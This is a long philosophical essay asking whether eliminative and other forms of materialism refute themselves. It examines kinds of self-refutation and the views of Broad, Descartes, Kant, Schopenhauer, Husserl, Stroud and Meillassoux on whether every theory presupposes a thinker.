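# Does materialism about the mind refute itself? The argument that every theory presupposes a thinker

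## What eliminative materialism denies, and three ways a claim can defeat itself

Eliminative materialism is the view that some or all of the mental states people name in everyday talk, above all beliefs and desires, do not exist. An eliminative materialist accepts that people have brains and that brains produce behaviour, but she rejects the ordinary description of what happens in between. She expects a mature science of the mind to drop beliefs much as medicine dropped demons. Since at least the 1920s, critics have raised the self-refutation objection, which holds that nobody can assert such a view without showing it to be false, because asserting it requires a belief, a meaning or a thinker that the view rules out. Versions of the objection differ in what they say the materialist presupposes, and critics have aimed some of them at materialists who never denied that beliefs exist. How much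 any version proves depends on exactly what the materialist denies and on what it means for a view to refute itself.

### Beliefs, demons and light

Maria takes an umbrella because she believes it is raining and wants to stay dry. Explaining people's behavior by their beliefs, desires and intentions is called folk psychology, and it follows rough rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, a typical rule is that a person who wants X and believes that doing Y is the best way to get it will tend to do Y unless something interferes.

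Maria's belief and her desire are both propositional attitudes, which are states directed at a proposition. She could take other attitudes to the same proposition, such as hoping or fearing that it is raining. Her belief also has intentionality, the property of being about something. It is about the weather, whereas a puddle is not about the rain that made it. Her belief's content is what she believes. Philosophers usually specify a content by the conditions under which it would be true. The belief that the dog bit the postman and the belief that the postman bit the dog use the same concepts but differ in content because different events would make them true.

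Eliminativists usually treat folk psychology as a theory, with beliefs and desires as its unobserved causes, and then argue that the theory is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they need only show that people have a concept of belief that sets some requirements, and that nothing in the world comes close to meeting them. We can conclude that there are no cherubs, for example, even though cherubs aren't part of any scientific theory.

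In 1974, Steven Savitt distinguished two ways a theory can give way to a better one. When physicists worked out electromagnetism, they changed their conception of light a great deal but still accepted that light exists, identifying it with a form of electromagnetic radiation. In the case of demons, people concluded that there had never been any, because nothing in the modern account of schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome resembles a malevolent spirit closely enough to count as a demon. Eliminative materialists expect people to reach the same conclusion about beliefs.

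A reductive materialist holds that beliefs exist and are physical states, presumably states of the brain. She expects them to be explained as light was, by being identified with something physical. She can therefore say "I believe this theory, and my belief is a brain state" without contradicting herself. A critic who insists that asserting a theory takes a belief has not refuted her, because she agrees that she has beliefs. He needs a further argument, perhaps that no brain state could be a belief, or that a belief with purely physical causes could not be justified.

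Philosophers took a while to distinguish eliminating sensations from reducing them to brain processes. In 1965 Richard Rorty proposed both that what we call sensations are nothing but brain processes and that there are no sensations. Lycan and Pappas (1972), in *What is eliminative materialism?*, argued that he could not have it both ways. If "sensation" means something non-physical and everything is physical, then the word denotes nothing, just as "unicorn" denotes nothing, and everyone who ever reported a sensation believed something false. This is elimination. If the word has no such meaning and denotes certain brain processes, then "There are sensations" is true because those processes exist, and the position is reductive. Rorty had also suggested that we keep tables and discard demons because it would be so inconvenient to stop talking about tables. But he admitted that it would be highly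 impractical to stop talking about sensations too, which makes them seem more like tables than demons.

The boundary is still blurry in places. Some philosophers would drop a mental category from science because it lumps together unlike things, as Paul Griffiths argued about emotion. This is not elimination in the present sense, because the things in the category can still exist, as weeds do even though botany has no use for the category. Stephen Stich, who made a well-known case against belief in 1983, later doubted that there is any principled test of how wrong a theory must be about a thing before we should say that the thing does not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that we can know "demon" refers to nothing without an agreed theory of reference, which seems right but does not settle the harder cases. The blurriness matters for the self-refutation objection because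 an eliminativist who retreats to saying that people have something fairly like beliefs will probably escape the objection, but only by ceasing to be an eliminativist about belief.

Lycan and Pappas were writing about sensations. As Lycan later recounted, the focus of eliminativism shifted in the 1980s to the propositional attitudes, with Paul Churchland, in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), among the leading advocates. The thesis was now that no creature has ever had a belief, a desire, an intention or a hope. This makes self-refutation a much more pressing worry, because someone who denies beliefs can't say that the rest of us hold false beliefs about them, as someone who denies only sensations can say about sensations.

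C. D. Broad had already noticed the difficulty in 1925. In *The mind and its place in nature*, he listed seventeen possible theories of how mind and matter are related. Four of them, including the one he called Pure Materialism (roughly what philosophers now call eliminative materialism), make mentality a "delusive" characteristic, one that seems to belong to certain things but in fact belongs to nothing. He dismissed all four in a single paragraph. Broad argued that to call mentality delusive is to say that people misperceive or misjudge it to belong to something. But a misjudgment is a judgment, and a judgment is a mental event, so mentality does belong to something.

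Given Broad's definition of "delusive", this is a real contradiction, and it would be one even if nobody ever asserted the theory. But the definition builds a misjudgment into the view under attack. Broad allowed that some characteristics, such as being a fire-breathing serpent, apply to nothing. A materialist could say the same of mentality without adding that anyone misjudges anything. She would then need another explanation of why people say they have minds, and Broad's argument shows only that this explanation cannot mention mistaken judgments.

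Broad thought that reductive materialism was absurd as well, but his argument against it was quite different and took a dozen pages. For instance, one can sensibly ask whether a movement of molecules is swift or slow, but not whether an awareness of red is. He also remarked, in the spirit of the quick refutation, that if behaviourism (the reductive theory he had in mind) were true, people would be making a mistake that they could not even have thought of unless behaviourism were false. This remark depends on his claim that we could never have got the idea of experience from observing bodies alone.

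### Contradiction, performance and lost grounds

A critic who says that a theory defeats itself might mean several things, the strongest of which is that it is "self-contradictory", to use Broad's word. A self-contradictory claim is false because of its content alone, whoever says it and whatever the world is like. An obvious example is "It is raining and it is not raining". A less obvious one is "There are no truths", because if it were true, there would be at least one truth.

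The sentence "Nobody is now speaking" contains no contradiction, but anyone who says it aloud makes it false. It is often true in a library at night, if "nobody" means "nobody here", and someone who writes it on a card in a silent room may well be writing a truth. This is performative self-refutation, in which the act of asserting a consistent claim guarantees that the claim is false.

A third kind of failure concerns reasons, as in the claim "I never have good reason for the statements I make". Some philosophers have classed this with the performative cases, but Bardon argues in *Performative Transcendental Arguments* that this is a mistake. My making the statement does not show that I have a good reason for it, so the statement may be true. But if it is true, I am not entitled to make it. Bardon calls such claims self-stultifying; here they are called self-undermining, meaning that if they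 were true, nobody would have good reason to accept them. His example is eliminative materialism, and he credits the argument to Richard Swinburne. If there are no beliefs, then nobody can defend a belief in eliminative materialism, so the theory is either false or indefensible. This is a much weaker charge than calling the theory false, since there may be many truths that nobody could have good reason to accept.

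J. L. Mackie worked out the logic of several of these cases in "Self-Refutation: A Formal Analysis" (1964), which Brandon (1982) summarises in *Quantifiers and the Pursuit of Truth*. Mackie considered phrases that turn one statement into another, such as "Ann is saying that ..." or "John knows that ...". Let d be any such phrase, and let N be the statement that d holds of nothing. For "Ann is saying that ...", N is "Ann is saying nothing". If d holds of N, then d holds of something, so N is false. For example, if Ann is saying that she is saying nothing, then she is saying something. Mackie called this pragmatic self-refutation, and it applies to every d. N can still be true when nobody presents it in that way. Ann may be saying nothing, for instance, and tell us so in a written note. Similarly, "Nobody is now speaking" is false whenever someone says it aloud, but it can be true when nobody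 does.

Stronger results need stronger assumptions about d. Knowledge, for example, entails truth. If John knew that he knew nothing, he would both know nothing and know something, so he cannot know that he knows nothing, although it may be true. The argument for "it is true that ..." uses the opposite entailment, from any statement to the statement that it is true. Here N is "there are no truths", and N entails that N is true, so N entails its own falsehood. Mackie called both results absolute self-refutation, but only the second makes N itself impossible.

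The most useful case here is what Mackie called operational self-refutation, which concerns what a speaker commits herself to by seriously asserting anything. Mackie proposed that if someone coherently asserts that grass is green, she thereby coherently asserts that she believes that grass is green. If so, she cannot coherently assert that she believes nothing, because she would also be asserting that she believes that very claim. Writing the claim down instead of saying it does not avoid the problem, because written assertion carries the same commitment.

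John Finnis, a legal philosopher who adopted Mackie's scheme, held that an operationally self-refuting proposition is inevitably false. Brandon replies that this confuses the proposition with the act of asserting it, and I think most logicians would agree with him. Descartes could never coherently have asserted that he was not thinking, but it is true now that Descartes is not thinking, and other people can say so.

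### The linking premise

With these distinctions in hand, the self-refutation objection to a theory T takes the following general form. M stands for whatever the theory denies.

1. S asserts T.
2. Whoever asserts anything has M.
3. If T is true, nothing has M.
4. So S has M (from 1 and 2).
5. So T is false (from 3 and 4).

The argument is valid. If S asserts something, and everyone who asserts something has M, then S has M; and if S has M, then it is not the case that nothing does. The objection would need only one belief to succeed, since T is a universal denial. (An eliminativist who denied desires and kept beliefs would have nothing to fear from a belief, so M has to match what she in fact denies.)

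The conclusion is that T is false, not that it is impossible. In a world with rocks and no speakers, nobody asserts anything, so premise 1 has no counterpart and "nothing has M" may be true. T therefore contains no hidden contradiction of the kind found in "there are no truths". This does little to help eliminative materialists, because their claim is about the actual world, where at least one person has asserted it.

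Premise 1 is hard to dispute, at least for S, and premise 3 only states what the theory is, so whether the argument succeeds depends almost entirely on premise 2, the linking premise. That premise covers every assertion, so the critic could have used S's assertion of "The soup is cold" instead of T. The self-reference gives the critic a tactical advantage, because the eliminativist can hardly complain that nobody has asserted anything when she has just done it herself, though she might try to find another word for what she did. It adds no evidence that asserting something requires a belief. Without the self-reference, the critic's argument is that people assert things, that asserting requires beliefs, and that therefore there are beliefs.

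The usual reply is that this begs the question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the eliminativist holds that all the capacities we now explain by beliefs, including assertion, in fact work without them. The principle that assertion requires belief is part of folk psychology, which the eliminativist rejects. I don't think this settles the matter, since a premise does not beg the question merely because the other side rejects it. But it does mean that the critic needs some support for the premise linking assertion to belief beyond the fact that everyone finds it natural.

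*Pragmatic Reflexivity In Self-defeating And Self-justifying Expressions* (2006) similarly argues that all arguments of this type rely on a premise, rarely stated, that the failure of some assertion entails the arguer's conclusion. That premise is a truth of logic when the failure is purely logical, but it needs its own argument when the failure comes from the act of asserting.

Bardon lists claims that refute themselves once one grants the right background assumption. P. J. Zwart held that any act of thinking or asserting requires succession in time, in which case nobody can deny the passage of time without showing that time passes. Descartes argued that nobody could have the idea of a supreme being unless a supreme being had caused it. If he was right, "there is no supreme being" refutes itself whenever a person thinks it. Few people conclude that atheism is self-refuting. They reject Descartes's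 assumption instead, and an eliminativist claims the same right to reject the assumption about belief.

Critics have tried at least five things in the place of M, and the linking premise is not equally plausible for all of them:

- A subject. It is difficult to see how there could be an assertion with nobody to make it, but this may tell us very little about what sort of thing the asserter is.
- A capacity to reason. A parrot can produce the sentence "there are no beliefs", and we do not count the parrot as defending a theory. Here the objection bears on arguing for T more than on uttering it.
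- A belief. The simplest version, that one must believe whatever one asserts, is false, because people lie. The critic can fall back on saying that an asserter must have some belief or other, such as the liar's belief about what his listener will swallow.
- A content. Noises that mean nothing do not assert anything, so this link looks strong. It threatens only a theorist who denies content to sentences as well as to thoughts.
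- An experience. Nothing in the ordinary idea of assertion obviously requires that asserting feel like something, and a critic who chooses experience will probably need a different route.

A critic of eliminativism can retreat from claiming that people must believe what they assert to claiming only that they must have some belief or other. Arguments about scepticism allow a similar retreat. Asserting "no one knows anything" does not require knowing that no one knows anything, since people often assert falsehoods. But it may still require knowing how to make an assertion, as *Pragmatic Reflexivity* suggests. An eliminativist can ask whether what the critic calls "some belief or other" is also just a skill.

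An asserter can also present herself as having something she does not have. G. E. Moore drew attention to sentences such as "It is raining but I do not believe that it is raining". Asserting this is absurd, yet the sentence contains no contradiction and may be true, since it could be raining while I, misled by a forecast, do not believe it. The absurdity disappears in the past tense ("it was raining but I did not believe it") or in the third person.

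*Pragmatic Reflexivity In Self-defeating And Self-justifying Expressions* compares Moore's sentence with "It is raining but I am not asserting that it is raining", and the two fail differently. Asserting the latter makes it false, because the speaker has just asserted that it is raining. Both halves of Moore's sentence can still be true when someone asserts it. It fails because a successful assertion is supposed to convey what the speaker believes, and the speaker takes back in the second half what he conveyed in the first.

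An eliminativist about belief is much like Moore's speaker. If there are no beliefs, then she does not believe that there are none, so her theory commits her to "There are no beliefs, and I do not believe that there are none". This sounds absurd, and a critic may fairly say that she is breaking the rules of assertion as we know them. Mackie's operational result supports only that criticism, since it concerns what a speaker commits herself to by asserting something. Brandon suggests that any assertion also plausibly entails certain facts, including that the speaker exists and is using a language. To show that eliminative materialism is false, the critic must show that these facts include the speaker's having beliefs.

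## Descartes, Kant and Schopenhauer: whether a theory needs a thinking subject

The speaker's existence is about the least an assertion could require. Descartes made his own existence the first certainty of his *Meditations* (1641). Even if a demon were deceiving him about everything else, the demon would need someone to deceive, so "I exist" had to be true whenever he said or thought it. Some later philosophers went further and held that every theory presupposes a thinking subject, and that a materialist, who says there is only matter, has left herself out of her own account. Whether anything like this follows from Descartes's argument depends on why "I exist" is certain.

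### Why nobody can persuade you that he does not exist

"I think, therefore I am" looks like an inference, and logicians can write it down as one. If a has some property B, then there is something identical to a:

B(a) → ∃x (x = a)

Standard logic proves this formula. But Jaakko Hintikka, in *Cogito, ergo sum*, a 1962 paper published in Portuguese in 2021, argued that the proof misses Descartes's point. The proof works for any property, so "I walk, therefore I am", which Pierre Gassendi put to Descartes as an objection, would be just as good. It also works only because standard logic assumes that every name refers to something that exists. Hamlet thought many things, but nobody infers from this that he existed. Someone who writes "I think" in the form B(a) has therefore already assumed that he exists.

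Hintikka's alternative rests on a definition. Let p be a sentence and let a be a name, a pronoun or a description. Then p is existentially inconsistent for the person a refers to if and only if "p, and a exists" is inconsistent. The test requires a logic that does not assume that names refer. His example is "De Gaulle does not exist", which is existentially inconsistent for De Gaulle because adding "and De Gaulle exists" produces a contradiction. A newspaper could print the sentence and be right, but De Gaulle could not use it to convince anyone who knew he was the speaker.

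"I" refers to whoever is speaking, so "I do not exist" is existentially inconsistent for everybody, because adding "and I exist" produces a contradiction. The sentence alone is not a contradiction, and the state of affairs it describes is possible, since none of us existed before we were born. Its negation, "I exist", is self-verifying whenever someone says it. On Hintikka's reading, Descartes is both speaker and audience when he tries to persuade himself that he does not exist, and he fails for the same reason he would fail to persuade anyone else. He can still consider that he might not have existed. The word "think" in "I think, therefore I am" names the act in which the certainty appears, and Hintikka compares the relation between the two halves of the sentence to that between a source of light and the light it gives.

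Hintikka wanted to contrast this performance with an inference, but Mitton (1972), in *Professor Hintikka on Descartes' "Cogito"*, pointed out that the performance depends on one. He imagined a millionaire who reads his own will onto a tape that begins "Now that I do not exist". Perhaps the millionaire asserts something true when the heirs play the tape. If we rule this out by insisting that people assert things only at the moment of speaking, then "I do not exist" is false whenever somebody asserts it, but only because whoever asserts something exists. A listener who hears "I do not exist" over the telephone relies on that principle to conclude that the caller is wrong, and any other assertion would have shown him equally well that the caller exists. Hintikka had largely conceded the point already. In a 1963 reply, which Walton (1977) quotes in *Performative and Existential Self-Verifyingness*,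 he saw no incompatibility between calling the cogito a performance and calling it an inference.

So even here there is a linking premise, that asserting something requires the speaker to exist. It is about as secure as such a premise can be, but it gives a critic of materialism little help. If we apply Hintikka's test to "Everything is made of matter", adding "and I exist" produces no contradiction, unless I could not be made of matter. The same goes for "There are no beliefs", unless I could not exist without having some. The test rules out only theories that imply the theorist does not exist, and most materialists do not hold such a theory. Peter Unger did defend one in 1979, when he argued that our concept of a person is incoherent and that there are therefore no people, himself included.

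### Lichtenberg's lightning

Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, an eighteenth-century physicist and aphorist, thought that even "I exist" claims too much. He suggested that we should say "it thinks", as German speakers say "it lightnings". When lightning flashes, there is no separate thing that does the flashing. Perhaps Descartes found only thinking when he looked, and added the "I" for practical convenience. This objection also applies to Mitton's principle. "Whoever asserts something exists" is true enough, but it assumes that every assertion has someone who makes it.

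Derek Parfit developed the suggestion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He accepted that people exist, but thought that a person is nothing separate from a body and a series of connected thoughts and experiences. He concluded that we could describe our lives completely without mentioning people, in what he called an impersonal description. Instead of "Maria remembers the sea and wants to go back", we could say that an experience of the sea occurred in connection with a certain body, that this caused a later apparent memory, and that a desire accompanied the memory.

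Bernard Williams had argued in 1978 that no such description could work, because it would leave no way to say which thoughts go together. If it is thought that P and it is thought that Q, it does not follow that it is thought that P and Q, because the two thoughts might, as Williams put it, be "separate". Now suppose that a thought occurs to the effect that Q is not doubted, and that a doubt about Q also occurs. If there are no thinkers, any doubt about Q anywhere seems to make that thought false. But Williams held that the doubt should falsify the thought only if the two are not separate, that is, only if they belong to the same "thought-world". Grouping thoughts into thought-worlds more or less amounts to assigning them to thinkers.

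Davies, in *The Impersonal Formulation of the Cogito*, found this unconvincing, with some reason. The thought was that Q is not doubted. If Q is doubted anywhere, that thought is false, whichever thought-world the doubt occurs in. We could protect the thought by rewriting it as "Q is not doubted by A", but that brings in a person, and Williams needed to show that we must bring one in. Nor does the failure of P and Q to combine show that they had different thinkers, since people often believe two things without ever putting them together, and some of their beliefs contradict each other. Williams therefore uses "separate" in different senses in the two halves of his argument.

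Davies shows that the impersonal description is coherent, but it could still be a poor one. Davies accepts that it provides no basis for sorting thoughts into thought-worlds. This is a lot to give up, since we want to distinguish one woman who has conflicting thoughts about Q from two women who disagree about it. The obvious remedy is to sort thoughts by the body or brain in which they occur. This would give Williams the relation he was asking for, in terms that any materialist would accept.

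Parfit later withdrew part of his claim. In Parfit (1999), *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes*, he credits Quassim Cassam with showing that an impersonal description leaves something out. The content of my thought "I am late" depends on whom it is about, so a full report of it must say that it is about me, and therefore that I exist. Parfit accepts this but denies that it makes people into anything extra. A full report of the thought "That is my audio system" must likewise say which audio system the thinker has in mind, and an audio system is still only some interacting components. He retreats to a weaker claim about imagined beings who otherwise resemble us but have no concept of a thinker. They have the concepts of stones, trees and their own bodies, and they regard experiences as things that occur rather than things somebody has. He is inclined to say that their way of thinking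 about the world would be no worse than ours.

Other philosophers still think Lichtenberg was wrong. McGinn, in *The Cogito*, sympathises with Gottlob Frege's reply that a thought has to be somebody's, as a pain does. But McGinn adds that "someone exists" falls short of Descartes's conclusion that *he* existed. Christopher Peacocke, in *Descartes Defended* (2012), holds that Williams's discussion leaves a version of Lichtenberg's objection unanswered, but that a proper account of what conscious states are can answer it.

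Even if they are right that thinking always has a thinker, this should worry a materialist only if the thinker could not be a material thing, and several of the philosophers in this dispute believe that it is one. According to Parfit, Williams held that each of us is a human body, and Thomas Nagel that each of us is an embodied brain. Parfit himself later held that we are only the parts of human beings that, strictly speaking, do the thinking, a view Olson (2015) criticises. Williams could therefore insist against Lichtenberg that thoughts need a subject and still hold that this subject is a human body.

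### Kant on what must accompany my thoughts

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, revised in 1787), Kant gave the thinking subject a more important role than Descartes had. The "I think", he wrote, "must be able to accompany all my representations". A representation is any state that presents something to the mind, such as a perception or a thought. Kant meant that I must be able to add "I think" to each of my representations, though I need not actually do so, because a representation that I could not recognise as mine would be nothing to me.

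The reason is that judging requires a subject to combine representations. To judge that the flash came before the bang, one subject must have both and be able to take them as parts of a single experience. It is not enough for one person to see the flash and another to hear the bang. Kant mentions a verse whose words are distributed among several beings, one word to each, so that none of them thinks the whole verse. Any theory consists of many thoughts that somebody has to hold together, so Kant's condition applies to materialism too.

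Kant's predecessors had concluded from this that the soul is a substance, a thing that can exist on its own, unlike a dent, which can exist only in a surface. In the chapter called the Paralogisms (fallacious arguments), Kant set out their reasoning roughly as follows.

1. Whatever can be thought only as a subject exists only as a subject, and is therefore a substance.
2. A thinking being, considered merely as thinking, can be thought only as a subject.
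3. Therefore a thinking being is a substance.

The argument uses "thought" in two senses. In the first premise, it concerns how an object of any kind could be given to us. In the second, it concerns only the role that "I" plays in my own thinking, where I am always the one who judges and never something that I predicate of something else. I cannot leave this role while thinking, but that doesn't show what occupies it. Kant wrote that the "I" represents only a subject of thoughts equal to X.

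Two of Kant's illustrations are especially useful to a materialist. The first answers the example of the verse, which seems to prove that a thinker must be simple, since parts that each had a piece of the thought would never have the whole. Kant replied that the unity of a thought might be collective and belong to many substances acting together, just as the motion of a body is the combined motion of its parts. In the second illustration, one elastic ball strikes another and passes on its whole motion. A series of substances could pass on their representations in this way, together with the consciousness of them. The last would then remember everything its predecessors had gone through as if it had happened to itself, so my sense of having been the same "I" all my life does not prove that one substance has lasted all that time.

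Kant rejected materialism. He thought it could not explain how I am constituted as a thinking subject, because nothing in space is simple, whereas the "I" of thinking is. But he said that the rival doctrine of an immaterial soul could not explain this either, and he allowed that what appears to our senses as a body might, in itself, be what thinks. His official position is that we cannot know what the thinking subject is in itself. Someone who wants to use the "I think" against materialism therefore needs a further premise about the nature of the subject, and Kant had argued that the "I think" alone cannot supply one.

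### Schopenhauer's laughing Olympians

Arthur Schopenhauer, who considered himself Kant's true heir, thought that materialists blunder at the start. He opened *The World as Will and Representation* (1818) with the words "The world is my idea". He explained that a person never knows a sun or an earth, but only an eye that sees a sun and a hand that feels an earth. A few sections later he argued against materialism, roughly as follows.

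1. The materialist begins with matter, which she takes to exist in space and time quite independently of anyone's knowing about it. She then explains chemistry by mechanics, plants by chemistry, animals after plants, and finally knowledge, as something that happens in the brains of certain animals.
2. But the matter she began with is an object that someone represents. It is extended, it lasts, and it acts on other matter, and space, time and causality are forms in which a knowing subject represents things.
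3. There is no object without a subject.
4. So her first step already assumed the knower whom she claims to produce at her last.

Schopenhauer said we ought to burst out laughing, like the gods on Olympus, when the materialist reaches the last step. He compared the materialist to Baron Münchhausen, who pulled himself and his horse out of the water by his own pigtail. In the second volume, published in 1844, he called materialism the philosophy of the subject who forgets to take account of himself.

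The argument is itself circular. "There is no object without a subject" is a truism if "object" means something that somebody represents, just as there are no photographed mountains without cameras. But the materialist said that matter exists, and to refute her Schopenhauer needs the claim that matter cannot exist unless somebody represents it. That claim rests entirely on the second premise, which he took from Kant. A materialist who rejects that premise, and thinks that space existed before anyone had a conception of it, hasn't forgotten anything but disagrees with Schopenhauer about what matter is.

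Schopenhauer understood the materialist's side better than many who have repeated his slogan. In the same discussion he granted that inorganic matter existed before plants, plants before animals and animals before people, and that a long chain of causes had to come before the first eye could open. But he also held that this whole past depends for its existence on that first eye, even if it belonged to an insect. He called this an antinomy, a conflict between two conclusions that both seem unavoidable. In 1844 he wrote that it is as true to say the knower is a product of matter as to say matter is merely the knower's representation, but that each statement is one-sided. At its most moderate, his objection is that materialism leaves out half of the account. A materialist could accept this if the missing half is only that some material things know about the others.

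### Husserl, and a blind spot in science

In the *Prolegomena to Pure Logic* (1900), Edmund Husserl argued that the worst objection to a theory is that it conflicts with the conditions that make any theory possible. His argument does not assume that matter depends on minds. Some of these conditions concern the person who holds the theory. She must be able to distinguish judgments she has grounds for from mere prejudice, since otherwise her theory is no better than an arbitrary assertion. Other conditions concern the theory's content. A theory consists of propositions put forward as true, some of which follow from others, so no theory can consistently imply that there are no truths or that nothing follows from anything.

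A theory that violates the conditions about grounds is self-undermining, as defined earlier, and one that violates those about content contradicts itself. Husserl's main target was psychologism, the view that the laws of logic describe how human beings happen to think. He argued that if truth depended on the human constitution, there would be no truths if no creatures had that constitution. But it would then be true that there were no truths, which is a contradiction.

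This is a powerful argument against anyone who makes truth depend on human psychology, but it does not apply to most materialists. Husserl limited its scope, and did not think it absurd in this sense, for example, to deny that we can know things as they are in themselves. He also called the conditions ideal, meaning that they hold for any possible knower, whatever its psychology. A materialist can say that people have grounds for their judgments, that some of those judgments are true, and that brains enable people to make them. Husserl's charge applies to her only if her materialism obliges her to deny one of these claims, and that has to be shown case by case.

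Adam Frank, Marcelo Gleiser and Evan Thompson (an astrophysicist, a physicist and a philosopher) revived the complaint about the missing subject in *The Blind Spot* (2024). The title refers to the spot where the optic nerve leaves the retina, where we see nothing and don't notice the gap. In their view, many scientists and philosophers treat the scientific description of the world as a view from outside all experience, although people reached it by abstracting from experience. In one of their examples, temperature, people began with feelings of hot and cold, noticed that liquids expand when they get warmer, built thermometers, fixed scales by the freezing and boiling of water, and eventually explained temperature by the motion of molecules. They think the mistake is to conclude that the motion of molecules is what is real and that felt warmth is an appearance that physics has replaced.

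If you put one hand in iced water and the other in hot water, then move both to a lukewarm bowl, the bowl will feel hot to the first hand and cold to the second. A thermometer gives one reading, and we rightly trust it over our hands. So a science that began with felt warmth can go on to correct it, and the fact that people first learned about temperature by feeling it doesn't show that temperature depends on feeling. Schopenhauer concludes that it does, but Frank, Gleiser and Thompson do not. They describe a loop in which we are parts of the world that science studies and know that world only through our experience. They object to materialists who use experience as evidence and then deny that it exists. Frankish's illusionism raises the question of whether anyone can coherently do that.

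### What we must believe, and what is so

All these arguments, which philosophers call transcendental arguments, start from something about our own thinking and conclude that something else must be true. In 1968 Barry Stroud published an objection to all such arguments, which Bardon explains with a schema. The first premise, Q, is some obvious fact about our mental life, such as that I can tell which of my experiences came first. The second premise is that Q would be impossible unless P, where P is something that a sceptic doubts, such as that there are lasting objects outside my mind. The conclusion is P. Stroud objected that the sceptic can always accept Q and say that, for Q to be true, it is enough that we *believe* P or that P appears to be true.

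To get from there to P itself, Stroud thought, one needs either of two unattractive principles. One is a form of verificationism, on which we could not even have the belief unless we could find out whether it was true. The other is idealism, on which there is no difference between how things are and how they must seem to us. Schopenhauer readily accepted idealism, so Stroud's objection explains rather well why Schopenhauer's argument needed the premise about space and time. Anyone who rejects both principles is left with a much weaker conclusion. If Kant is right about the "I think", then perhaps a theorist must regard herself as a single subject who holds her thoughts together, but it does not follow that she is one.

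Stroud later came to value arguments with this weaker conclusion. He called a belief invulnerable if we could never find both that people hold it and that it is false, though such a belief may still be false. Bardon finds little comfort in this. If we have to believe something only because we cannot think otherwise, we may just have discovered our own limitations.

But Stroud had mentioned a possible exception in 1968, a privileged class of statements whose truth would follow from someone's asserting them, denying them or saying anything at all. Bardon argues that some transcendental arguments can be recast to use such statements. He calls them performative because they start from the sceptic's act of stating her doubt. His best example is the cogito, which Robert Stern had already presented in transcendental form: I think; to think, it is necessary to exist; so I exist. Stroud's reply fails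 against this argument. If the sceptic says that perhaps I only believe that I think, she grants that I think, because believing is itself a case of thinking.

The gap therefore closes completely for the claim that thinking is going on. For the claim that someone is thinking, it closes only if we add the principle that thinking requires a thinker, which Lichtenberg challenged. We cannot defend that principle by saying that we cannot conceive of a thought that belongs to nobody, because, as Stroud would point out, this is a fact only about what we can conceive.

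The argument also depends on how one defines the act of making a statement. Bardon's definition requires a conscious person to take part in making the statement at the time. He explicitly excludes a message on an answering machine and ant tracks in the sand that happen to look like a sentence. On this definition, "I am making a statement" entails "there is a conscious person", and nobody can state that there are no conscious persons without being wrong. The argument is sound, but someone who doubted that there were conscious persons would also doubt that anyone ever makes a statement in Bardon's sense.

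When the conclusion goes beyond the arguer's own thinking, the argument depends on other theoretical commitments. Hilary Putnam argued that if we had always been brains in vats, with no contact with brains or vats, our words "brain" and "vat" could not refer to such things, so we could not even say that we were brains in vats. Bardon points out that the sceptic can reject the theory of reference behind this, or admit that her words may not mean what she supposed. He concludes that she can keep her doubt in the face of such an argument, but must give up something else to do so.

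Descartes argued in the *Discourse on the Method* (1637) that he could pretend that he had no body but not that he did not exist. He concluded that he was an immaterial substance whose nature was only to think. The certainty of his existence does not carry over to this conclusion. Antoine Arnauld objected at the time that a man might be certain that a triangle is right-angled and still doubt that the square on its longest side equals the sum of the squares on the other two. His doubt would not mean that the triangle could exist without that property. Likewise, I may be certain that I exist and doubt that I have a brain, even though my brain is doing the doubting. Thinking that I am immaterial does not make it true, so the statement is outside Stroud's privileged class and his objection applies to it in full.

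### Before the first eye opened

An older reply to Schopenhauer is that what we know first need not have existed first. We infer a burglar from a broken window, but the burglar was there before the window broke. Similarly, we know about matter only by perceiving and thinking, but perceiving and thinking may still have come about because matter came to be arranged in certain ways.

Quentin Meillassoux gave this reply its best-known recent form in *After Finitude* (2006). Scientists date the formation of the Earth to roughly four and a half billion years ago, perhaps a billion years before there was any life on it. Meillassoux calls such events ancestral. He asks how they can be understood under correlationism, his name for the view that we can never consider the world apart from its relation to a thinking subject. Philosophers who hold this view usually accept that the Earth formed before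 there was life, but add the qualification "for us" or "for human beings". Meillassoux thinks this qualification destroys the statement's meaning, because the geologist meant that the Earth formed when there was nobody to whom it could appear.

One possible answer is that many events go unobserved, such as a vase falling off a shelf in an empty house, and that a philosopher can account for them by saying what an observer would have seen. Meillassoux replies that the vase falls in a world that already contains observers, whereas the Earth formed before there was any observation, and scientists can also date when observation began. A Kantian may answer that the subject who makes knowledge possible is not an object in time and did not begin at any date. Meillassoux responds that this subject must have a point of view on the world and that, as far as we know, it can have one only through a living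 body, which comes into existence at a particular time.

This probably does not refute an idealist who is willing to accept the consequences. Schopenhauer considered the example of the first eye and concluded that time is a form of our representation, so that the long past before the first knower is something that knower had to represent as lying behind it. This view is consistent, but it implies that the geologist's sentence is not true in the sense in which she understood it, and most people will think it more likely that Schopenhauer was wrong about time. Meillassoux's example is best taken as showing what we must give up if we turn a condition on knowledge into a condition on existence.

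A theory is also distinct from what it is about. The theory that the Earth formed four and a half billion years ago needed geologists. It didn't exist at the time, and never would have if nobody had evolved, but the Earth formed without it. "No one was thinking anything four billion years ago" even passes Hintikka's test, because I can add "and I exist" without contradicting myself.

### Which materialism survives

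A materialist can accept everything that these arguments establish if she holds that thinkers exist, that each is a physical thing or consists in physical things and what goes on in them, and that they appeared late in the history of the world. She agrees with Descartes that she exists whenever she says so. She agrees with Kant that her theory requires something to hold its parts together, and she expects this to be a brain, or many parts of one working together. She can reply to Schopenhauer that her account does include knowers, near the end because that is when they appeared. This position is reductive materialism, along with weaker views such as Parfit's, on which a person is distinct from her body without being anything over and above it. She may well be wrong, and perhaps no arrangement of matter could think, but showing this would take an argument about matter and thinking, not just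 the fact that she has stated a theory.

A materialism on which nobody thinks or asserts anything fares worse, because its defender has to say what she is doing when she defends it. Lichtenberg helps her less than she might expect, since his objection removes the thinker but keeps the thinking. A materialist has the same problem if she calls a list of particles and forces complete and means that no knowers exist. She doesn't need to add a soul to the list, but she has to accept that some of what is on it amounts to somebody's knowing something.

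It is less clear whether the cogito refutes an eliminative materialist who denies only beliefs and desires. Descartes counted doubting, affirming, willing and even sensing as kinds of thinking. If doubting and affirming are attitudes to propositions, as they appear to be, then his certainty that he was thinking included certainty that at least one propositional attitude existed, and she must reject it as he described it. She can still say that something was certainly going on in Descartes, and that "doubting" was the best word the seventeenth century had for it. We cannot tell from the cogito whether she is entitled to this redescription, because Descartes took for granted that he knew what doubting was.

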